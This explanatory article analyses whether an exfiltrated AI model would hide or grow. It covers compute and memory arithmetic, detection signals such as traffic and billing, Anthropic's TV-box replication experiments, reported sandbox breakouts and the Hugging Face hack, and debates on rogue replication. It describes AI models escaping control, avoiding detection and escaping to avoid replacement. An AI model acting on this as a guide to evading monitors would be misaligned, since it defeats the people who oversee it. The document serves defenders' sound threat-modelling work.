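# Stealth or growth: what an escaped AI model would trade off, and what defenders could detect

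## What is an exfiltrated model, and why would hiding and growing conflict?

An exfiltrated model is an AI model that has been copied, without permission, onto computers its developer does not control. A thief or a disloyal employee could make the copy, but AI safety researchers worry most about a model copying itself. No model is publicly known to have escaped this way. One that did would have to obtain computers to run on. Taking more of them would let it do more, but would also give more people a chance to notice. How sharp this conflict is matters a lot to defenders, because a model that must expose itself to grow is a much easier problem than one that can grow unseen.

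### Weights, inference and compute

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer sets these during training by running enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the output is good. Training a leading model is slow and very expensive, but the finished file can be copied quickly and at little cost, and anyone with a copy can run the model without training it again.

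Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and the processors have to work through the weights again for each piece, so the weights have to stay in fast memory while the model is running. Compute means the processors, memory and running time that this uses. For large models, the processors are mostly GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics that also suit this kind of arithmetic.

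A stolen model file sitting on a disk uses no processing power, costs almost nothing to store, and is unlikely to be found by accident. Copying the file gave defenders a single chance to catch the theft, but once somebody starts inference, the model uses compute every hour it runs, and each hour gives defenders another chance to detect it.

A model running on someone else's computer is "exfiltrated" only if its developer did not agree to this. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and people run those models on their own machines every day.

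### Where the idea comes from

Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, argued in 2023 that self-exfiltration, a model's ability to copy out its own weights, is a key dangerous capability. His rule of thumb was that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. When the model runs elsewhere, the developer can only contact whoever runs the machines and hope for an answer, even if the developer still legally owns the model. Leike also thought the loss of control would probably be permanent, since copies and backups are easy to make and very hard to track down completely.

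He kept the ability apart from the wish. A model that can copy itself out may have no inclination to, and whether it has one is a question about its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developer intends. But a person could also instruct a capable model to leave, so good alignment does not settle the matter. Tighter security has an awkward side effect too, in that the models which still get past it will be the more capable ones. (On what an escaped model would do next, Leike's guess was fairly modest.)

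The idea also comes from the testing of AI models. In July 2023, METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023) describes this threat model, which covers an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges it meets in the wild. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for instance by running code. The threat model does not require an escape, so it also covers an agent that somebody released on purpose.

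Kinniment and co-authors broke the sequence into 12 practical tasks instead of trying to run it from start to finish. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) counts three of those tasks as bearing on self-replication. The agents of 2023 managed only the easiest of the 12, but that result is now dated. In August 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the company's models as able to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems when safeguards are insufficient.

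Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a variant of the definition that puts more weight on hacking. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* quotes this version, which covers whether a model can make progress towards "accumulating resources" and "surviving autonomously" when no human steps in to stop it. The definition treats these as parts of one capability, but when humans do step in, accumulating resources can make it harder to survive.

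### Four things that go by the name of escape

This vocabulary reached the news in the summer of 2026 and lost precision. In July, ABC News ran the headline *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). In August, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, sent out a newsletter by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) titled *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, which could easily suggest that the models were now at large. Both pieces were about models that had got out of a test and hacked another organisation, which is serious but does not mean that any model's weights had been exfiltrated.

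In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), Oliver Sourbut distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration from inside. He worries that without these distinctions, people will overreact to some events and underreact to others.

Breaking in means gaining access to a system without authorisation. It has happened, and it is the most familiar of the four because human criminals do it all the time. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year, but still calls the problem largely manageable.

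Agents have also broken out of sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers where developers test them, by getting past the limits on what their code can reach. One incident in July 2026 was both a breakout and a break-in. OpenAI's models got around the controls separating them from the internet and then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

An exfiltrated model is one that has fully escaped, meaning its weights have been copied to outside hardware and are running there. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* calls this a rogue external deployment and adds that whoever runs the copy could retrain it to remove its safety training. In October 2026, Sourbut described full escape as "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

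He said the same of infiltration, in which a model uses its existing access to an organisation against that organisation. One form would be an unsanctioned copy running on the developer's own machines, which requires no weights to leave. "Perhaps nearby" seems right for infiltration. In May 2026 METR reported on what new models could get away with inside four AI companies. According to Wiblin, a podcast host who covered the report, models at all four could start "minimal rogue deployments" to pursue their own aims, such as acquiring more compute. The investigator whom METR placed at Anthropic found cloud jobs there that no monitoring covered. He also found that the models were too bad at some of the necessary steps to do meaningful damage for now.

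An AI agent can break out of its sandbox without escaping, because its code normally runs on a different machine from the one that holds its weights. This distinction came up in the discussion under *but have the weights left the server*, a LessWrong post about the Hugging Face incident. An agent normally depends on three computers, or at least three separate systems. An inference server holds the weights and produces the text, a second machine keeps the agent going by passing text back and forth, and a third, the sandbox, runs the agent's code. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox has left the third machine, but its weights are still on the first, where developers commonly limit how much data can flow out.

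This makes a full escape during that incident unlikely, and one commenter knew of no sign of a breach involving weights. But the argument relies on how such systems are usually built, and another commenter who used it admitted that the separation was an assumption. *But have the weights left the server* demands that a developer show, after every breakout, that no copy left. That seems fair, because only the developer has the records to check.

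### The tradeoff

Suppose a model has fully escaped and a copy is running on a modest amount of compute. With more compute, it could run more copies in parallel or finish the same work faster. It would also be harder to get rid of, because shutting down one machine would not stop a model that runs in fifty places.

All of this leaves traces, which together make up the operation's footprint. Idle processors become busy. Network traffic rises because the weights are a very large file that has to reach every new site, and because the copies may communicate with each other. If the operation pays for compute, it leaves payments and accounts in somebody's name. If it steals compute, the victims may notice slow machines or much higher bills.

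A little arithmetic shows how quickly this adds up. Say each machine has a chance *p* of being found out in a given month, independently of the others. With *n* machines, the chance that defenders find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, a single machine has a 1% chance of being discovered in a month. The chance that at least one machine is discovered rises to about 10% with ten machines, about 63% with a hundred and over 99% with five hundred, even though each machine is no easier to spot.

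The chance of finding all *n* machines in the same month is *p*ⁿ, which is close to zero even for ten machines. Growth therefore makes it much more likely that somebody notices a machine, but that discovery is much less likely to end the whole operation. This calculation assumes that each machine is found independently, which underestimates defenders' chances of finding them all. Copies of one operation tend to share software, accounts or network addresses, so an investigator who has found one machine knows much better what to look for on the rest.

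A trace goes unnoticed unless someone records it and someone looks at the record. Telemetry is the records that machines, networks and cloud services produce about their own activity, such as processor load, logins and charges. Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. In the July 2026 incident, by OpenAI's timeline, agents regained internet access on 8 July and a security alert set off the investigation on 19 July, eleven days later. A false positive is an innocent case that a detector flags. A detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent machines will produce about a thousand false alarms when it watches a million of them.

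How much an extra unit of compute shows depends on where it comes from, and there are broadly three sources.

- **Renting it.** Cloud companies sell time on their machines to anyone who can pay. A paying customer has no victim to complain, but does need money and an account, and the seller can carry out a know-your-customer check, which means verifying who is buying.
- **Hijacking servers.** Here the owner bears the load and the cost, and may notice either. Human criminals have done this for years in the form of cryptojacking, the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. A newer relative is LLMjacking, the use of someone else's AI model or AI account at the owner's expense.
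- **Spreading over many small devices.** Home computers and routers are examples. A group of compromised devices under common control is a botnet. The burden on each owner may be slight, but there are a great many owners, and the devices have to exchange traffic to work together.

Not every model could use all three. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, is too big to run unnoticed on a few hacked machines, the way people used to imagine an escaping AI would. He roughly guesses that it needs twenty or thirty top-end GPUs. Relatively few data centres could host it, and an intruder would be occupying millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so he concludes that somebody would notice. He is probably right about a model of that size, but a smaller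 model would fit on far more of the world's machines.

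## How much computing power does such a model need?

The compute a model needs depends mainly on its size and on what it is trying to do. Size comes first because a machine that cannot hold the weights in fast memory will run the model very slowly or not at all. Simple multiplication is enough for a rough estimate.

### The memory arithmetic

Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights. The memory needed to run it is roughly

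parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

During training, a parameter usually takes up 16 bits, or two bytes. People who run a finished model often round its parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte, which is called quantisation. This makes the model slightly worse but cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Working memory holds, among other things, the model's record of the text it is processing, which grows as the text gets longer.

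A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs 13.5 GB for its weights (27 billion × 0.5 bytes). That fits on a single gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory and leaves about 10 GB for working memory. Millions of people own hardware like this, and a busy graphics card in a private home does not look suspicious. The owner might notice a noisy fan, a sluggish computer or a higher electricity bill.

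A model with one trillion parameters needs about 500 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, far more than any gaming card holds. A common type of data-centre server has eight processors with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total, so the model would fit on one with 140 GB to spare. At 16 bits per parameter, it would need four servers. Such a server can draw about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as eight American homes use on average. It is almost always in a data centre, where somebody rents it by the hour or has paid a lot for it, and where the operator can see how heavily it is being used.

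The largest models need more than that. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, some leading models may have upwards of 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits that makes 2,500 GB. Four of the servers above have 2,560 GB between them, which leaves almost no working memory, so a fifth would probably be necessary. This is 32 to 40 processors, a little above Goedecke's guess of twenty or thirty for Claude Mythos. (Newer processors have more memory each, which would bring the number down.)

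| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest ordinary hardware | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | Cheap single-board computer | The owner, if they check |
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | Ordinary laptop | The owner |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | Gaming computer | The owner |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | One eight-processor server | Data-centre operator, whoever pays |
| 5 trillion | 2,500 GB | Four or five linked servers | The same people, with more to see |

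These figures are minimums, and small models need much more. In Saxton (2026), *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, a 1-billion-parameter model at 4 bits should take 500 MB by this arithmetic, but its file was 768 MB and its memory use peaked at about 1.3 GB. A 4-billion-parameter version needed an estimated 3.6 GB instead of 2 GB, which was more than the 3 GB free on Saxton's small home computer. One reason is that quantised files often keep some parameters at higher precision. The software also uses memory, which matters much less when the weights fill a whole server.

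Saxton's experiment also suggests that a very small model can run with few noticeable signs. The computer warmed from 54 to 68 °C but kept controlling the lights. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than he reads. (A token is the piece of text a model writes at each step, on average about three quarters of an English word.) But when he told the model to refuse requests for any device not on a list of three, it produced a command to switch on a garage light that did not exist. A model like that seems unlikely to manage an operation of its own.

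### Anthropic's television boxes

Capable models are big, and small ones make silly mistakes. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, studied how close models are to being both small and capable. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported several separate experiments, and much of the later argument came from people treating them as one.

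In an experiment that tested only hardware, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, each with 4 GB of memory. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 into 15 parts, and each box did its part of the calculation and passed the result on. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights would need about 13 GB, more than three times the memory of a single box. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, which is about 34,000 tokens, or some 25,000 words, a day.

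差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, points out that the boxes work one after another, so they spend most of their time waiting. Adding more boxes in this way makes room for a larger model but does not make it write faster. The model did not copy itself onto the boxes in this experiment, because the researchers put it there.

A different experiment tested whether a small model can get another model running on an unfamiliar machine. This is hard because every machine has its own software and errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a downloadable model with 9 billion parameters, succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware, which ranged from a hobbyist's circuit board to a Mac and a high-end gaming card.

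Zhou and Freeman also let new copies of this model inherit the work and short notes of earlier ones. Over six generations, the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr). Letting the small model query a stronger one made little difference, because it often failed to identify what help it needed.

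In the experiment that came closest to self-replication, researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, closed the network off from the internet, and told an AI agent to spread through it. The agent had to find the other machines, get into them and set up a working model on each. Of the downloadable models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger one from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 39 of the 40 installations worked. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

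Finally, the researchers estimated how fast a replicator on real TV boxes would spread by combining the boxes' measured speed with the amount of work an installation takes. According to 爱范儿, one installation would take about 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B. Zhou and Freeman put the doubling time at "days".

The imitation devices did not ask for a login, so the authors call their results an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. They also write, in a line Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

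### The critics' case

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, thought the headline went well beyond the evidence. According to Nolan, he complained that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread, and that the target machines were deliberately left open. He wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) includes similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was less critical and saw the study as a reminder to watch for when a new ability appears.

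Kurtzer is right about the facts, but not all his objections are equally relevant here. The agents had orders to spread, so the study doesn't show whether a model would do so without them. Those orders don't affect the measurements of memory and speed, which would be the same either way.

The missing login matters more because it removed most of the work of breaking in. The study therefore doesn't show how often an agent would succeed against devices with normal protection. Still, the assumption is not absurd. Criminals have taken over millions of badly secured TV boxes, so many weak devices exist.

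The most damaging point is that the controlling model, GLM-5.2, was too large for the imitation devices and stayed on a separate server throughout. It installed a much smaller model on them, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so the model directing the spread did not copy itself. Switching off that one server would presumably have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator would have no central point to shut off, which would be true of the future replicator they have in mind but was not true of the one they tested.

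*AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Arntz, 2026) points out that the study did not show any model that was both capable enough to complete the process and small enough for the devices.

### From staying alive to training a successor

An escaped model whose only goal is to keep running needs just enough memory for its weights and a processor of some kind. That processor can be as weak as the ones in the TV boxes.

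Useful work takes more computing power, because it requires generating many tokens and somebody may be waiting for the result. A single installation takes the boxes a day or two. A gaming card can run a model of that size around a hundred times as fast, at tens of tokens a second, so it might finish a day's work in well under an hour. Work that only a leading model can do needs enough hardware to hold that model, which means one or more data-centre servers.

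The computing resources needed to run many copies depend heavily on where they run. In a data centre, one set of weights in memory can serve many conversations at once, and each extra conversation needs only its own working memory and a share of the processors' time. An operation could therefore grow considerably inside one server, and the main outward sign would be a higher load. Scattered devices can't share weights this way, so each device or group of devices has to hold its own full copy.

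Zhou and Freeman's team worked this out for Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes. With 15 boxes to a copy, a network of that size would hold about 133,000 copies. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that its total computing power would only equal that of about 40 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, or five servers. It takes some 50,000 boxes to match one H100, so the number of infected devices is a very poor measure of how much work an operation can do.

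Growing from one copy to 133,000 would also take time, because it requires 17 doublings. If each doubling took only the 28 to 51 hours needed for an installation, and defenders removed nothing, the growth would take three to five weeks. Finding and breaking into the devices would take additional time.

A network like that could not feasibly train a successor from scratch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each training token. For 27 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a modern model, this gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so 40 of them would need nearly five years. The boxes would be much slower than 40 real H100s, because processors have to exchange huge amounts of data during training and home internet connections are slow.

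Finishing the same training in three months would take nearly 800 H100s, or about a hundred servers drawing around a megawatt. A leading model would need far more. The data centre's staff, electricity supplier and accountants would all have some record of an operation that size. Adjusting an existing model with a little extra training takes much less computing power, and a few processors can be enough for a small model, so defenders should not assume that an escaped model would stay unchanged.

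### Would the traffic give it away?

A model that copies itself must also move its weights, and a common objection is that somebody would notice. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported this view from security experts after an earlier replication test on servers, with a weight file of about 119 GB. They expected moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company network to produce a lot of suspicious traffic, provided somebody was monitoring it. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, did not think a model as powerful as Mythos could feasibly replicate at present, because it needs too many resources.

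The objection is strong for large models. A 2,500 GB file takes more than five and a half hours to cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection, even if nothing else uses it. The same problem arises when the model first leaves its developer. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents that might spread without taking their weights along, lists the size of weight files as one reason current models would find it hard to copy their own weights out.

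Transfer volume is a much weaker signal for small models. A 13.5 GB file crosses the same connection in under two minutes and is about as large as two hours of video at the highest streaming quality. A home internet provider that looked only at volume would have no reason to flag it.

The direction of the traffic is a better clue, because TV boxes receive a lot of data but rarely send gigabytes to a box in another household. Stanciuc reports this as one of the defenders' advantages, since internet providers could detect large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate. Providers could also look for a model split over several boxes, because the boxes have to keep exchanging data for as long as it runs. None of this shows on the television, so only the provider could notice it, not the owner.

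An exfiltrated model's weights are not normally on a public site, so each new copy has to come from an existing one. A transfer between two TV boxes looks less ordinary than a download. Zhou and Freeman note that a replicator might download its weights again from a public site instead of carrying them, but this only works if somebody has published them.

### How the minimum is falling

Developers keep improving small models, so the size needed for a given level of ability falls over time. A task that needs a server one year may need only a gaming computer the next.

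In 爱范儿's account, a model that replicates itself must be small enough for the hardware it runs on, which for a group of TV boxes means at most roughly 30 billion parameters. It must also be capable enough to replicate, which in Anthropic's simplified test took about the level of GLM-5.2. In October 2026 no model met both requirements. But small models had been gaining 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. At that rate they would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, which implies that they were only about three points behind when the study came out.

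Zhou and Freeman call the timing a rough estimate, and there are reasons to expect a later date. A small model may do well on benchmarks and still lose track of what it is doing in a long task, as the small models in the study did. GLM-5.2 also passed an easy version of the test, so matching it would show only that a small model can pass that version. 爱范儿 estimates that a model that fits on such devices and can replicate is a year or two away.

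A one-year delay would change little for defenders, though. Small downloadable models trail a larger one by months on this measure, and hardware too weak for a job today may be good enough before anyone replaces it.

Progress in small models does not make a leading model any easier to hide. A leading model that escaped tomorrow would still be large enough to need one or more servers, which would confine it to places where operators measure the load and bill for it. A model that fits on a gaming computer or a few TV boxes avoids most of that monitoring, but it is slower and makes more mistakes. The difficult case for defenders is the best model that can run on hardware nobody monitors, and it gets more capable every year.

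## Would it hide or grow?

Nobody has observed an escaped model choosing between hiding and growing, so the published case for each rests mostly on argument. Most writers on both sides accept that an escaped model would struggle to keep pace with the companies developing AI, but the two sides draw opposite conclusions from this.

### The case for staying small

In a 2023 essay on self-exfiltration, Jan Leike described a fairly unambitious future for an escaped model. He thought it probably could not build better models than the big developers, because that takes many GPUs and world-class research skill. It could try to improve itself with more training, but it would then have its own alignment problem, since the retrained version might not share its aims. So it would slowly go out of date. Leike guessed that it might run a business, possibly a criminal one, to cover its computing bills.

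Whether it could make a living this way depends on whether it can earn enough to rent its hardware. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) asks whether an AI could reliably earn $1 an hour if a GPU costs $1 an hour. If it earns more, it can also pay for copies, and the margin determines how fast. At that price, a copy that earns $1.10 an hour makes a profit of $2.40 a day, so it needs 300 days to save a month's rent for a second copy. A copy that earns $2 an hour needs 30 days.

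Competition would reduce that margin. One reply to *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 post about AI agents that fund themselves, argued that any company could start a new AI worker for less than an AI on its own needs to keep running. Companies get compute and electricity more cheaply, and they already have customers. The reply applied the same argument to crime, where cartels and intelligence agencies could run their own models.

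This seems right about honest work but less convincing about theft, because a model running on stolen machines pays no rent. The post predicts many scams and ransomware attacks, since agents without legal or ethical limits might earn more. If so, the businesses most likely to survive competition are scams and ransomware, whose victims complain.

The other reason to stay small is to avoid attention, which is the main threat to something that people can switch off. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in reply to Segerie that an operation spending millions of dollars on compute would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which the authorities have many ways of finding. The more work its copies did, the easier they would be to detect and shut down.

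But people also react to harm, and a small operation might cause very little of it. One participant in that discussion gave only about a 60% chance that humanity would hunt down every autonomous AI. They knew of no law against an AI running by itself if it broke no other law, and a worldwide hunt would need the help of dozens of countries. An operation that bothered nobody might therefore survive even after being noticed.

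### The case for growing

A hidden model keeps the abilities it escaped with, while developers release better models every few months. Defenders can use those newer models, so the hidden model's methods of avoiding detection also become less effective. If it has any aim beyond survival, waiting makes that aim harder to achieve.

The risk of falling behind gives an escaped model a good reason to grow only if it can grow very large. Ngo pointed out that to stay relevant, escaped models would have to improve as fast as the leading companies do, with far less compute. Training even a 27-billion-parameter successor in three months would take nearly 800 H100s. An operation that grew from one server to ten would still have only 80, and it would be easier to notice.

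One participant suggested that a model good at hacking could take a shortcut by stealing the leading companies' progress. But those companies are among the organisations with the most reason to expect a break-in, and the escaped model would be stealing a different model, possibly with different aims.

Copies also protect against loss. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes a study of an experimental AI-driven worm, a type of malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Individual break-in attempts often failed, but other copies tried the same machine again, and defenders had no central point to switch off.

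However, protection against loss only explains why an operation would have several copies, not thousands. If it has ten, defenders are already very unlikely to find them all in the same month unless the copies share a weakness, and in that case a thousand copies may all be lost for the same reason.

The last argument for growth is that hiding may get harder. One participant in the 2024 discussion expected rogue AIs' position to worsen over time as people became more careful about who gets new chips. Clark suggests that humans may need to release their own AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells.

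Suppose, for illustration, that a single hidden copy has a 1% chance of being found each month. It then has about a 55% chance of going undetected for five years. If defenders improve enough to double the monthly risk every year, that chance falls to about 2%. A model that expected defenders to improve that quickly would have much less reason to wait.

An escaped model would still need a way to turn early growth into lasting safety, and growth attracts defenders' attention. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 LessWrong post about the same worm study, argues that a slower infection is harder to see but gives defenders more time to react. Defenders also won't improve everywhere at once. One commenter on the post thought that a worm carrying only known exploits could get into roughly half of American organisations.

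### The 2024 debate

Segerie's post appeared in May 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. He thought people were neglecting autonomous replication so badly that the field's first proposal should be a nonproliferation treaty. He did not expect the first replicating AIs to be deadly on a large scale, but he worried that nobody could get rid of them afterwards. He saw a 60% chance of a gradual and irreversible loss of control once such AIs could also adapt, hide and resist shutdown. He guessed that the world had between six months and five years.

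Ngo thought nearly the opposite. He called the threat overrated for models of roughly human ability. While a few escaped models were struggling to survive, companies would be giving sensitive work, including AI research, to millions of other models that might be just as badly aligned. He compared the worry to focusing on North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to build something worse than nuclear weapons. He also said that autonomous replication began mainly as a convenient benchmark of ability, and that people had since mistaken it for a prediction.

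Segerie answered that if the companies paused AI development, an escaped model might keep improving. Ngo replied that a world capable of enforcing a pause could easily throttle rogue AIs too. Another participant was less sure and thought fairly powerful AIs on the loose might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

They also disagreed about rented compute. Ngo thought it would be hard to stop escaped models from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. Others pointed out that suitable processors were scattered among many sellers and private owners worldwide. One participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, and nobody had checked who they were. This is a single anecdote from 2024, but it shows that the customer checks Ngo's argument relied on were not in place everywhere, although governments could introduce them.

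The participant who argued most carefully that rogue AIs would be hard to eliminate did not say that they would get even 5% of the world's GPUs, and thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply. Ngo mostly argued against large operations. Both positions allow for a small operation that lasts for years, so much of the dispute was about how bad such an operation would be.

METR went further in its own analysis of rogue replication. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, it found no decisive barrier to rogue agents reaching the scale of thousands or even millions of human-equivalents, meaning enough compute to do the work of that many people. It also thought that hidden clusters of machines would make a complete shutdown impractical. Finding no decisive barrier is a much weaker claim than predicting that agents will reach that scale. The low combined computing power of two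 million TV boxes also suggests that millions of human-equivalents would need a lot of data-centre hardware.

### Selection instead of choice

The arguments so far have treated the model as a planner that picks a strategy, but copies that grow could come to outnumber the rest without any planning. If 99 of 100 copies stay where they are and one doubles every month, that one will have become 1,024 after ten months. Copies that grow will then make up more than 90% of the total, even though none of the original 99 changed its behaviour.

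Now suppose that defenders remove 99% of the growing copies, because they are easy to see, and only 10% of the others. About 10 growing copies remain, along with 89 that stay put. The types that spread are those that copy themselves faster than defenders remove them, so defenders partly determine which types spread. If defenders removed only the copies that were easiest to detect, the remaining population would be harder to detect.

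Segerie thinks selection would also act on goals. Whatever aims the first copies had, later copies would tend to behave as if they valued their own survival. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on AI and natural selection, starts from the similar idea that evolution would be a natural explanation for why an alien intelligence might want to dominate us. A commenter under *The Agentic Clusterfuck* compared the effect on alignment to a cancer that eventually gets past the body's defences.

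The argument from natural selection is weakest on variation, because selection needs differences that offspring inherit, and a copied file is normally identical to the original. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* points out that the agents in the worm study were static. The information available to them changed, but their tools and the software around the model were meant to stay the same.

The differences would have to come from copies that changed their own instructions, notes or weights. Zhou and Freeman's experiment with inherited notes suggests how this might start, because later copies of a small model did better without any change to its weights. But those copies did better because earlier ones passed on what they had learned, which can happen without selection. Ngo thought evolution was far too slow to compete with people who improve AI on purpose. Segerie agreed that it was slower,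 but expected open-source developers to do much of the improving for it.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, describes agents that can vary more easily because they spread without taking their weights along. A few text files, about 50 KB in all, define such an agent's character and aims, and the agent runs on a model hosted on someone else's servers. It can copy those files in about a second and rewrite any line of them. It also uses few resources of its own, so it looks much like any other web service that calls a language model. But it depends on the company running the model. According to the essay, probably only a few companies then had models good enough for this, which would give those companies a very effective way to intervene.

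One commenter on the essay compared these agents to species that breed fast or slowly. Fast breeders, such as mice, have many offspring, give each little care and lose most of them, while slow breeders, such as elephants, have few and give each a lot of care. Biologists call these species r-selected and K-selected, after the symbols for a population's growth rate and for the number that an environment can support. The commenter expected the agents to be extreme fast breeders that would fill any niche, and every similar niche nearby, almost as soon as one of them could survive there. The author largely agreed but thought slow breeders might come later.

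The contrast also applies to models that carry their weights with them. A model that needs a whole server for every copy will spread slowly whatever its aims, while one that fits on a gaming computer can run on far more machines. The commenter thought it would help to meet clumsy replicators before competent ones, since people would at least get some practice. That is reasonable, but practice on fast and careless replicators may not prepare defenders for slow ones.

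### A scenario with numbers

*AI 2027* is a 2025 forecast, written as a story, about how very capable AI might arrive. Alvin Ånestrand, who writes the blog Forecasting AI Futures, wrote an alternative version in which AI models replicate out of control. Unusually for a scenario, it gives dated figures for the models' population, so readers can compare it with actual events.

In Ånestrand's scenario, the problem starts in mid-2026, when somebody publishes the weights of a capable model. The first rogue AIs don't have to escape, because people release them deliberately or carelessly, often with some cryptocurrency to get started. The number of rogue AIs reaches about 100,000 by November 2026, a million by early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

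The population would have to double about every nine days to grow from one copy to 100,000 in five months. It could double more slowly if many people released copies at the start, as they do in the story. Growth then slows as shutdowns and shortages begin to limit it.

In November 2026, 70% of these AIs are trying to make money, 20% are waging cyberwarfare, 7% have other goals and 3% aim to cause destruction. Governments go after the most harmful first, because removing all of them would mean shutting down most of the world's data centres. Later in the story, a cloud company notices several accounts buying unusually large amounts of compute with cryptocurrency and realises the customer may be an AI. Instead of telling the authorities, someone at the company copies the model's weights and sells access to it, so the detection makes things worse.

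As of early December 2026, no model was publicly known to have replicated by itself in the wild. The closest case involving many rogue agents was the July attack on Hugging Face. According to *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test, and about 700 of them took part directly in the attack. The post's author understood that each agent had a fixed budget and stopped when the budget ran out. The agents were not copying themselves onto new machines to keep going.

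If there were 100,000 rogue AIs, each with a one in 10,000 chance of public exposure in a given month, we would expect about ten cases a month, and the chance of a month with none would be about one in 22,000. If there were only ten, with the same odds, a whole year would pass without a case about 99% of the time. The lack of public cases is therefore strong evidence against the scenario's numbers, but almost no evidence against a few well-hidden copies.

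It would be unfair to treat the scenario as a failed prediction. Ånestrand compared several such stories in *What if Agent-4 breaks out* while preparing his own, and he says there that he is not trying to work out which is most plausible. The dates could also be wrong while the mechanism is right. A commenter on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* gave AI-driven worms a 20% chance of appearing by the end of 2026 and an 80% chance of being seen in the wild by the end of 2027. Another comment, on *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, predicted the first case by July 2027. Both predictions were about worms that run on downloadable models, which is a lower bar than the escape of a leading model.

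### What the answer depends on

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the model's goal. Leike imagines a model that aims for little more than to keep running, so a quiet niche would be enough. One participant in the 2024 debate worried most about an AI that somebody releases with the sole goal of copying itself as much as possible, which would grow by definition.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that a model might take extra compute simply because it has a hard problem to solve, since developers train models to be very aggressive about completing tasks. Such a model would have no obvious reason to stay hidden for years. It would probably take what it needed at once, which is easier to detect, and it might have no further use for the machines after finishing the task.

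A model's patience depends on its situation as well as its goal. In Ånestrand's story, the most advanced model escapes because its developer is about to replace it with a safer one. A model in that position can't wait for a better moment to leave. Once it has escaped, it no longer faces that deadline and could become much more patient. Defenders should therefore be wary of assuming that an operation will stay noisy because the escape was.

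Coordination between copies may matter even more, because one reckless copy can give investigators a lead to all the others. Copies with the same aims might agree to hold back, but they would have to exchange messages to respond to events together, and messages leave traces. If they don't communicate, they can't stop a copy that starts to grow, and the selection argument applies again.

This creates a problem for the most worrying scenario in the 2024 debate, in which dozens or hundreds of separate groups survive because defenders who find one learn little about the rest. Groups that separate could not restrain each other's growth, so over time some would probably grow and get caught. Defenders would then at least know that there was something to look for.

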